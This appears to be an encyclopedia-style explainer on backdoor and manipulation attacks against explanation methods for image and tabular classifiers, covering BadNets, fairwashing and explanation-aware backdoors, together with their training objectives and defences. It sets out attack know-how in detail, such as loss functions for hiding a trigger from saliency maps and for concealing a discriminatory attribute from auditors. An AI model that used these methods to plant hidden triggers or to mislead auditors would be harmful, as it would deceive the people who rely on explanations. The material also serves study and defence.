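# Backdoor attacks on explainable machine learning

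## What explanation methods report and what a backdoor is

Explainable machine learning is the attempt to show why a trained model gives the answers it does. The most common tools take one input, such as a photograph, and score each part by how much it mattered to the model's prediction. An analyst can then check whether the model relied on sensible evidence or on an accidental pattern in the data.

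A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model. The model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor from explanation methods, which some researchers had hoped would reveal backdoors because the explanation should point at the trigger. Noppel et al. trained image classifiers in which one small patch controlled both the prediction and the explanation, so the model gave the attacker's answer while the explanation showed harmless reasons. This is called an explanation-aware backdoor.

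### Scores for the parts of an image

Suppose a neural network classifies a photograph of a dog and a cat as "dog". The network computes a score for each possible class and predicts the class with the highest score. An explanation method assigns each pixel, or each patch of pixels, a number for how much it mattered to the "dog" score. A saliency map shows these numbers as a heat map over the photograph. The explanation is faithful if it shows what the prediction actually depended on.

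Explanation methods differ in how much access to the model they need. White-box methods compute their scores from the model's weights and the activity of its neurons. Black-box methods only send inputs to the model and record its outputs.

The simplest white-box method is the input gradient. It measures how much the score would change if one nudged each pixel by a tiny amount:

$$h(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

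Here $x$ is the image, $f_c(x)$ is the score of the predicted class $c$, and $h(x)$ is the resulting map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes how, in practice, users keep the largest value across each pixel's colour channels and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. The method has two known weaknesses. A gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, which is not the same as relevance. Gradients are also noisy in deep networks, so the map tends to look like scattered bright pixels instead of a dog.

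Grad-CAM produces smoother maps. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter produces an activation map, a coarse grid that records where in the image the filter responded. In the last convolutional layer the filters respond to fairly meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed adding up the activation maps of this layer, each with a weight for its importance to the class in question:

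$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th activation map, $y^c$ is the score of class $c$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is therefore the average gradient of the score over all cells of map $k$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that count in favour of the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which the method stretches to the size of the image.

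Grad-CAM also gives a different map for each class. For the photograph above, the map for "dog" highlights the dog and the map for "cat" highlights the cat. Noppel counted 36,871 citations of the Grad-CAM paper in February 2026 and gives the method's popularity as a reason for attacking it.

Relevance propagation works differently. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score at the output and hand it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. A conservation rule governs the process. The relevance in every layer must add up to the same total, and that total is the score itself:

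$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

$R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 holds the pixels. In the basic version each neuron $k$ divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to it during the prediction:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \cdot \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

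Neuron $i$ contributes its activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ik}$ of the connection. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2.

Bach and colleagues point out that many different maps satisfy the conservation rule and that some of them mean little. In their counterexample, the relevances add up correctly, but every input's relevance has the same sign as the prediction, as if nothing in the image counted against it. The rule guarantees the total, but not that it is divided correctly among the inputs. A later hybrid, Relevance-CAM, keeps the weighted sum of Grad-CAM but takes its weights from propagated relevance instead of gradients.

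Two black-box methods matter for the later cases. One of them, LIME, divides the image into patches and makes altered copies, about 2,000 by default, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the model on each copy to get a class probability, then fits a linear model to these probabilities. Each patch's score is its weight in the linear model.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and each feature's share is its average effect on the model's output across the possible combinations of the other features.

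All of these methods need shortcuts to summarise the behaviour of a very complicated function in a small set of numbers. Noppel attributes their vulnerability to these shortcuts, which an attacker who knows them can exploit. The methods also run separately, after the prediction. Noppel and Wressnegger observe in *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on explanations, that this separation lets an attacker make the explanation inconsistent with the prediction.

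### Ordinary backdoors

An ordinary backdoor changes the prediction but is not designed to control the explanation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *BadNets*. They added images with a trigger and a false label to the training data, then trained the network on the mixture. The network learned its normal task from the clean images and learned from the others to predict the false label when the trigger was present.

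Their first test used handwritten digits, with a few bright pixels in a corner as the trigger. They trained the network to label any digit with the trigger as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. It did this on more than 99% of images with the trigger. On clean images its average error was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained without the backdoor.

In their better-known test, Gu and colleagues trained a detector on photographs of US traffic signs in three classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings). The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the target class, the attacker's desired answer, was "speed limit". The detector classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on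 a stop sign near their office. The detector classified the sign in a photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

A buyer who tests such a model on held-out images will usually accept it, because those images do not contain the trigger. Average accuracy hides some of the damage. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and with a picture of a bomb as the trigger it fell to 76.3%. But a buyer can only notice such a drop by comparing the model with an honestly trained one, and a buyer who already had an honest model would have little reason to get another. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs, the new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

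Researchers describe a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker wants it to stay where it was. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all triggered inputs from other classes}}$$

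Counting only inputs from other classes can change the attack success rate. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over all test inputs, including those that already belong to the target class. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% under that definition and 0% if only inputs from other classes were counted. The two definitions give similar results near 100%, but low rates from different papers may not be comparable.

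### Why saliency maps seemed likely to expose a trigger

Explanations had already exposed models that accidentally relied on the wrong evidence. Noppel describes a well-known case in which an image classifier recognised horses by a horse photographer's watermark, and the explanations pointed to the watermark. A backdoor resembles this kind of error because the prediction depends on a feature unrelated to the task. If a yellow square makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a faithful explanation has to highlight the square.

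A developer can find a watermark before release because it recurs throughout the data, but a backdoor trigger appears only when the attacker chooses, which may be once or never. A saliency map can highlight the trigger only on an input that contains it, so the natural time to check is while the system is running, when software or an analyst examines the explanation of each incoming image.

As expected, explanations largely reveal the trigger of an ordinary backdoor, as long as the attacker does not try to manipulate the explanation. Noppel trained an image classifier with an ordinary backdoor as a comparison case, and in the examples shown, the input gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM all clearly highlighted the trigger patch. Other researchers had used this effect to build automatic trigger detectors.

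### What the attacker can aim for

An attacker can try to preserve, alter or ignore the prediction, and has the same three options for the explanation. Noppel sorts attacks by these options, which combine as follows.

| | Preserve the explanation | Alter the explanation | Ignore the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preserve the prediction** | No attack | Simple fooling | No attack |
| **Alter the prediction** | Full disguise | Red herring | Ordinary backdoor |
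| **Ignore the prediction** | No attack | Explanation-only attack | No attack |

In simple fooling, the trigger changes the explanation but not the prediction. For example, the model still classifies an image of a dog correctly, but the saliency map shows a square in the corner. In a red herring attack, the trigger changes the prediction and makes the explanation highlight something irrelevant. In full disguise, the trigger changes the prediction, but the explanation stays the same as it would be for that image without the trigger.

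The names of these attacks vary between publications. Noppel's dissertation calls simple fooling "prediction-preserving", the red herring "dual" and full disguise "explanation-preserving". The 2022 preprint called the whole family "blinding attacks". The defence paper *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) uses "Simple Fooling" and "Full Disguise", and the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) uses "red-herring" and "fully disguising" attacks.

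Whether full disguise is the most dangerous of these attacks depends on the task. *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, the published version of the preprint by Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, gives malware detection as a case where it is not. An attacker who makes a classifier call a malicious program harmless gains little if the explanation still lists the program's malicious features. A red herring that lists harmless features serves the attacker better.

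Attackers may also differ in how they want to alter an explanation. They may want the same fixed picture for every triggered image, or any map that is as far as possible from the original. They may also derive the false map from the true one, for instance by inverting it so that important regions appear unimportant and vice versa.

The experiments mostly use two measures of distance between maps to judge whether an explanation has stayed the same or matches the attacker's picture. The mean squared error is the average of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between two maps. Structural dissimilarity comes from research on image quality and is meant to reflect human vision by comparing the brightness, contrast and structure of the maps. Both measures are zero for identical maps and grow as the maps diverge. Structural dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, while the size of the mean squared error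 depends on how the maps are scaled.

Neither measure has an agreed threshold below which an explanation counts as successfully forged. Noppel and colleagues set none because they consider any threshold subjective, and instead print example maps beside the numbers. Reported distances are best read alongside such maps, and are meaningful mainly in comparison with others for the same explanation method.

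### Where the attacker gets in

What an attacker can achieve depends on which part of the system is within reach. Noppel distinguishes four points of access:

- The input. Anyone who uploads a file to a classifier can alter it first, and anyone with a sticker can alter a traffic sign.
- The training data. A supplier of images can slip doctored examples into a dataset before the developer trains on it.
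- The model. The attacker may be a contractor who trains it for a client, a stranger who publishes it for download, a cloud provider, or an intruder who replaces the file on a server.
- The whole system. A company that runs both the model and the explanation tool can answer an auditor's questions with explanations that it computed on a different, fairer model.

The earlier review by Noppel and Wressnegger counted only three, because it treated poisoning the training data as an indirect way of manipulating the model. Separating the two is useful because a supplier of data has far less control than a contractor who runs the training. Control of the whole system is very powerful but does not include every other kind of control, since a company that can overwrite any output of its own system still cannot change the data on which someone else trained the model.

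An attacker normally needs access to the model or its training data to plant a backdoor, and later needs access to the input to place the trigger. An attacker with access only to the input can also forge explanations, but must compute a faint disturbance for each image separately. Noppel reports that this takes about 90 seconds for a batch of ten images on an ordinary graphics card, with Grad-CAM as the target. With a backdoor, the attacker does the work once and then only has to paste the same patch onto any image.

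Most explanation-aware backdoors in the literature assume an attacker who controls training. This assumption is strong but plausible, because people often outsource training or download finished models. Abbasi and colleagues list tampered model files and compromised pre-trained components among the established routes for backdoors in computer vision.

In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, the client specifies the network's architecture (its layers and how they connect) and rejects any model that falls short of a target accuracy on held-out data. Even this attacker can therefore change only the weights, and must choose values that barely alter the predictions on clean inputs.

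## How two models can predict alike and explain differently

Two models can agree on every test image and still produce different saliency maps, because a model's predictions on realistic inputs only weakly limit its explanations. Anyone who controls training can therefore choose the model whose maps suit them, so an explanation can mislead even when the input contains no trigger.

Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal at every data point, perhaps because they record the same measurement twice. Model A outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, while model B outputs $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$. On the input (3, 3) both output 3, and they agree on all the other data too. Their input gradients have nothing in common:

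$$f_A(x) = x_1,\quad \nabla f_A = (1, 0) \qquad\qquad f_B(x) = x_2,\quad \nabla f_B = (0, 1)$$

An analyst would conclude that A uses only the first input and B uses only the second. Their predictions differ only at points such as (3, 0), where A outputs 3 and B outputs 0. No such point occurs in the data, so no held-out test set contains one.

Many other models agree with A and B on the data. For any number $\lambda$, the model $x_1 + \lambda(x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 3 on (3, 3), because the bracket is zero there. Its gradient is $(1 + \lambda, -\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$ this is (11, −10), so $x_2$, which A ignores, seems to matter almost as much as $x_1$.

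### From two inputs to any classifier

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, showed that nearly every classifier leaves this kind of freedom. Their simplest case is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (scaled to run from 0 to 1). The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the input gradient immediately exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The quantity $0.4 \cdot \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision:

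$$0.9\,\text{gender} + 0.1\,\text{income} + 1000\,(0.4\,\text{income} - \text{taxes}) = 0.9\,\text{gender} + 400.1\,\text{income} - 1000\,\text{taxes}$$

Gender made up 90% of the original gradient but now makes up less than 0.1%, and the explanation suggests a decision based on finances. This practice is named after *Fairwashing* (2019), which used simple, fair-looking rule lists to rationalise a black-box model's decisions.

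The general result depends on the data manifold, the thin, possibly curved surface that realistic data occupies within the space of all possible inputs. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, but most settings of those pixels look like static. The manifold has $d$ dimensions, and the full space has $D$. In the two-input example, the manifold is the line $x_1 = x_2$, so $d = 1$ and $D = 2$.

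Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth manifold with $d$ much smaller than $D$, and that the classifier $g$ has bounded derivatives. They scale explanations so that every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Then for any target explanation $h^t$ there exists another classifier $\tilde g$ such that, at every point $x$ on the data manifold,

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g,i}(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

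The two classifiers have identical training and test errors, but the second one's explanation is close to the picture the attacker chose. The proof splits the gradient at each data point into $d$ components along the manifold and $D - d$ components across it. Predictions on the data fix the components along the manifold, because moving in those directions leads to other realistic inputs. They don't constrain the components across it, which $\tilde g$ takes from the target. Only $d$ components can then differ from the target, each by at most 1, which gives the bound of $d/D$.

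With two inputs the bound is one half, which is too weak to be useful, but it becomes strong for images. For FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues treated 30 directions as enough to describe the surroundings of an image. Each image has 784 pixels, so the bound is about 0.04, which means a typical error of at most 0.2 on a scale one unit wide.

The theorem covers the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one variant of relevance propagation. It does not cover Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP. It also guarantees only that a suitable function exists. A network with a given architecture might be unable to represent that function, or training might fail to find it. These limits matter to an attacker who has to deliver weights for an architecture the client chose.

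Anders and colleagues therefore also tested whether ordinary training gets close. They trained a second network to minimise

$$\sum_i \|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\|^2$$

The first term keeps the outputs the same and the second pulls the explanation towards the target, a picture of the number 42. The number appeared in the explanations of test images from three datasets, with a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). The reported change in accuracy is about 0.2%, which fits the two simpler datasets. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%, depending on the explanation method. In practice, the manipulated networks were close to the original on the data but did not match it exactly.

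### Projecting explanations onto the data manifold

Predictions on the data do not constrain the part of an explanation that points across the manifold, so one remedy is to discard that part. Anders and colleagues estimate the directions that run along the manifold at a given data point and project the explanation onto them. Any two classifiers that agree on the data then have the same projected gradient. In the bank example, both the original and the altered model get weights of about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so the discrimination is visible again.

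The projected maps were also less noisy. Anders and colleagues had predicted this because training does not determine the components across the manifold, so they are more or less random. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) likewise found structure only in the part of an explanation that runs along the manifold.

The manifold is hard to find. For the two simpler datasets, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR10 images have no neighbours close enough for this, so the researchers trained a separate network to model the data, and the procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. They say the task is challenging and takes a lot of computation for large photographs. They also tried an adaptive attacker, who trains the model to forge the projected explanation directly. This attacker had much less success, but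 they tested only small images.

Projection also has a drawback in principle. In the two-input example, it turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), which makes the explanations of A and B identical even though the models compute different things.

### Curvature

An attacker who cannot change the model can still manipulate its explanations by altering the input image. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) used changes too faint to notice to give a photograph of a dog the explanation map of a cat, while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They tested this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and the predicted class never changed.

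The inputs that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. A small step along this surface keeps the score constant but can change the gradient's direction. The change is slight where the surface is nearly flat and can be large where it bends sharply. On a circle of radius 0.1, for instance, a step of 0.1 along the edge turns the perpendicular by about 57 degrees.

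Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs on the same surface. Then

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the distance measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The bound assumes that the gradient does not shrink to zero nearby. $\beta$ is a parameter of softplus, a smooth replacement for ReLU. ReLU has a kink at zero that creases the surface, and softplus rounds it off. A smaller $\beta$ rounds the kink more and lowers the maximum possible curvature.

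This suggests a defence that needs little extra computation. The original network still makes the predictions, but the explanations are computed on a copy with softplus in place of ReLU. In the experiments, lowering the softplus parameter $\beta$ recovered the original explanations of manipulated images, and attacks directly targeting the smoothed explanations were much less effective.

Models A and B have no curvature, so curvature cannot explain why their gradients differ, and smoothing would leave those gradients at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The bound limits how much one model's explanation can change between neighbouring inputs, whereas the Anders theorem concerns how much two models' explanations can differ at the same input. A defence against one problem may not help with the other.

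### Image classifiers with misleading maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already shown that large image classifiers can be altered in this way. They took three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned them, which means training them further. A penalty on the explanation accompanied the usual classification loss. There were four versions of the penalty:

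- Location fooling makes the map highlight the frame of the image, whatever the image contains.
- Top-k fooling lowers the scores of the pixels that the original network's map ranked highest.
- Centre-mass fooling moves the map's centre of gravity as far as possible from its original place.
- Active fooling swaps the maps for two classes, "African elephant" and "firetruck", in collages that contain both.

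Heo and colleagues counted an explanation as fooled when its distance from the original or from the target passed a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each kind of fooling, so the rates below can be compared across a row but not down a column. They measured the first three kinds on 10,000 validation images and the swap on 200 collages. The two figures for the swap are for the elephant and the firetruck. Each rate is for the explanation method that the fine-tuning targeted.

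| Fooling | Explanation method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Relevance propagation | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Top-k | Relevance propagation | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Centre-mass | Relevance propagation | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Centre-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
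| Active swap | Relevance propagation | 94.5% / 95.0% | 34.0% / 31.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Active swap | Grad-CAM | 1.0% / 70.0% | 76.0% / 87.5% | 4.0% / 0% |

So hiding the real evidence was easier than inserting a specific false explanation, and the swap failed almost completely on DenseNet121. Relevance propagation here means a coarse map at the network's last convolutional stage, which Heo and colleagues found easier to manipulate than a pixel-level map.

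The original networks classified between 72.4% and 76.1% of validation images correctly. Fooling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, though Heo and colleagues describe the loss as around 2 points. The largest drop, from 76.1% to 73.0%, was in the ResNet50 whose relevance maps highlighted the frame.

Fooling one explanation method sometimes fooled another. On ResNet50, location fooling aimed at relevance propagation also fooled Grad-CAM for 42.1% of images, but fooling aimed at Grad-CAM affected relevance propagation for only 0.8%. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, was harder to fool. Producing a convincingly false SmoothGrad map reduced the network's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among its five best guesses) by around 10%, a loss that a buyer could detect.

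Attackers can also manipulate feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that show what a unit or other internal feature of a network responds to. The method usually starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the feature responds as strongly as possible, so almost all its inputs look unlike any photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit that detects such synthetic images and redirects the visualisation method to a different unit. They could replace the visualisations of a whole layer while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An auditor who inspects the architecture could find the extra circuit. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by changing only the weights. Their main case is a weapon detector trained to classify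 assault rifles as harmless. After the manipulation, the visualisation of its "assault rifle" feature resembled a penguin, but the feature detected assault rifles as reliably as before. Accuracy on other weapons fell from 99.3% to 98.0%. Bareeva and colleagues also found a simple check, which is to look at the real photographs that activate the feature most, since the top 100 contained no penguins.

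### Hiding a sensitive attribute

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, applied the idea to models that make decisions about people. They used four datasets on income, credit, bank marketing and criminal reoffending, and tried to hide the role of attributes such as gender, age and race. Starting from a trained network with loss $L$, they continued training with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the attribute $j$, averaged over the $n$ people in the data:

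$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

The penalty targets only the gradient, but the attribute dropped in the rankings of all six explanation methods tested, including LIME and a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. In the income data, the SHAP approximation placed gender among the top five features for about 3,800 people before retraining and almost none afterward. LIME's count fell from about 4,000 to 29.

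Accuracy on test data fell more than in the image experiments, by an average of 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points depending on the dataset and attribute. The retrained model also gave a different answer from the original for 7% to 19% of the people in the test data, most often on the reoffending data. These pairs of models are much less alike than the theorem's two classifiers, so part of the change in the explanations could reflect a real change in how the model decides.

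Dimanov and colleagues argue that the retrained models still used the hidden attribute, because they were more accurate than models trained with the attribute held constant, so that it carried no information. A network can use an attribute even if its gradient with respect to that attribute is zero at every data point. If the data code gender as 0 or 1, for example, the output can be flat around each value and change in between. The accuracy comparison is indirect evidence, however, and the researchers' own plots show that the output's dependence on the attribute can change considerably after retraining. The fall in LIME's scores also fits a partial loss of reliance on the attribute, since LIME does not depend on the gradient at a single point.

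The retraining also had no consistent effect on fairness, with some models improving and others getting worse across six measures. Dimanov and colleagues also construct an example in which a model truly ignores age and still treats the young unfairly. It accepts both of the deserving older applicants but rejects the only deserving young one, because that person has an unusual value on another feature. Even a faithful explanation could not reveal this unfairness, because it would correctly give age no weight.

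### Whether the forged explanations are false

One could argue that these gradients are all correct. Model B does compute $x_2$, and the output of the bank's altered model would change sharply if an applicant's income rose and the taxes stayed the same. On this view, the explanations accurately describe how the models behave, but on inputs that never occur.

This defence of the gradient is correct, since the altered model does respond that way when one input changes alone. But an applicant who learns that income was far more important than gender would expect a higher income to help. Taxes rise with income, so if income goes up by 0.1, the score gains 40.01 from income and loses 40 to taxes, a net gain of 0.01. Changing gender from −1 to 1 adds 1.8. Among real applicants, gender has by far the larger effect, so the explanation is not faithful to the decisions the bank actually makes.

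*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that differ only on inputs away from the data. If the original and altered models both use a protected attribute to make the same predictions on real data points, a correct explanation of either model at those points must name that attribute. The argument requires the two models to share a mechanism on the data, as they do when the alteration only adds a second rule for unrealistic inputs. It does not settle the case of A and B, which use different inputs throughout and whose predictions on the data give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

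Heo and colleagues tested whether forging an image classifier's explanations also changes which parts of the image it relies on. They compared a DenseNet121 with a fooled version that produced forged Grad-CAM maps, removing parts of each image in the order of importance given by one of the maps. When they followed the original network's map, the predictions of both networks deteriorated almost identically. When they followed the forged map, the predictions deteriorated less than when parts were removed at random. The fooled network apparently still relied on the same parts of the image as before, although its map highlighted other parts.

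This evidence is good but not conclusive, because an image with parts removed is unrealistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation, since training never covered them. The 2026 work on Rashomon sets also found that models altered to mislead LIME and SHAP produced misleading results on two metrics that evaluate explanations by perturbing the input. Heo and colleagues did not train their network against the removal test, so a similar deception is less likely there.

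Black-box explanations depend on unrealistic inputs even more directly, because they query the model on such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as "dog". A SHAP explanation that blacks out pixels would partly measure this tendency. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a model relies entirely on a sensitive feature in its predictions for real people, yet the feature receives no credit. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) recommends computing Shapley values from realistic inputs only. Like projecting gradients, this typically requires an additional model of the data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that someone must also verify that model.

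The objection also fails when an attacker can choose the input, because it assumes that unrealistic inputs never occur. Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, creating an input that never occurred in the clean data. If an attacker can submit (3, 0), it matters a great deal whether the model is A or B. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models, unlike the projected explanation of (0.5, 0.5).

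## Three backdoors that control an image classifier's explanations

Heo and colleagues altered their networks' maps for every image, so an analyst could notice the change by checking the maps of a few ordinary photographs. With a trigger, the attacker avoids that risk, because the false map appears only when the trigger is in the image.

### A trigger that changes only the explanation

Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, trained classifiers in which a trigger changes the saliency map but not the prediction, a type of attack called simple fooling. They imagine an attacker who publishes a trained network for others to download. In their main example, the network detects diseases in chest X-rays, and a clinician uses the map to decide which part of the chest to examine. The trigger leaves the diagnosis unchanged but makes the map highlight the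 wrong area.

Each trigger was an ordinary change to the whole image. The trigger for the X-rays was a moiré pattern, the stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen, and the trigger for a set of bird photographs was a popular photo filter. A clinician who photographed an X-ray on a monitor could therefore set off the X-ray backdoor by accident.

Fang and Choromanska took an honestly trained network and trained it further on clean and triggered images. On clean images, a penalty kept the explanation map close to the honest network's map. On triggered images, a different penalty either pushed the map towards the frame of the image (the targeted version) or lowered the scores of the pixels that the honest network's map ranked highest (the untargeted version). They attacked three explanation methods: Grad-CAM, a form of the input gradient, and VisualBackProp, which combines the activation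 maps of successive layers without using gradients. The table gives the share of triggered images whose map changed as intended, with the targeted version first.

| Network and images | Grad-CAM | Input gradient | VisualBackProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, birds | 99.5% / 98.1% | 79.1% / 59.6% | 99.7% / 96.4% |
| ResNet50, birds | 99.8% / 99.7% | 43.5% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 77.3% |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | 83.7% / 88.0% | 75.0% / 63.1% | 94.0% / 99.2% |

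In every case, at least 90.7% of clean images kept a correct map. These rates depend on thresholds that Fang and Choromanska chose by eye, watching the maps change during training and deciding for each network and method when the maps looked sufficiently altered. On clean bird photographs, the backdoor lowered the VGG19's accuracy by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. It lowered the ResNet50's by at most 4.6 points, and sometimes not at all.

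A single network could also fool all three methods at once. For the ResNet50, attacking them together raised the success rate of the targeted attack on the input gradient from 43.5% to 95.7%. The procedure can also be reversed, so that the network gives a correct map only when the trigger is present. The trigger's owner can then reserve correct explanations for selected users.

Existing backdoor defences mostly failed. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that changes a model's predictions, flagged none of the networks because these triggers don't change predictions. Fang and Choromanska conclude that none of the four defences they tried is effective, but one of them partly worked in their tests. Smoothing fine detail out of the X-rays cut the success rate of the targeted attacks from 75–94% to below 20% and slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy. It worked less well against the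 untargeted attacks and did little against the photo filter.

This backdoor's main limitation is that its trigger moves only the heat map and does not change the prediction. It therefore doesn't help an attacker who wants a network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Fang and Choromanska present their attack as the first backdoor against explanations, but Noppel lists an earlier one, from 2019, by Viering and colleagues. That attack required adding a channel to the network, which a client who specified the architecture could notice. Noppel also credits Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) with a backdoor that changed the prediction and preserved the explanation. The idea of disguise therefore predates the 2023 work of Noppel and colleagues. They showed that one training objective produces simple fooling, red herrings and full disguise, and tested all three against several explanation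 methods.

### One training objective for three attacks

Noppel and colleagues also start from an honestly trained network and fine-tune it on a mixture of clean and triggered images. Each image $x$ comes with a wanted label $y$ and a wanted explanation $r_x$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the following loss small, summed over all the images:

$$L(x, y; \theta) = (1-\lambda)\, L_{CE}(x, y; \theta) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x; \theta),\, r_x\big)$$

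$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the wanted label, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The distance $d$ compares the network's explanation $h(x; \theta)$ with the wanted one, using either the mean squared error or structural dissimilarity. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the explanation counts relative to the prediction.

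For clean images, the wanted label is the true one and the wanted explanation is the original network's map. This keeps the network's behaviour normal for anyone who tests it without the trigger. The attacks differ only in what they ask for on triggered images:

| Attack | Wanted label with the trigger | Wanted explanation with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fooling | True label | A map chosen by the attacker |
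| Red herring | Attacker's class | A map chosen by the attacker |
| Full disguise | Attacker's class | The original network's map of the same image without the trigger |

For full disguise, the attacker computes the target explanation map before adding the trigger, because a patch with sharp edges can change the map even in a network without a backdoor.

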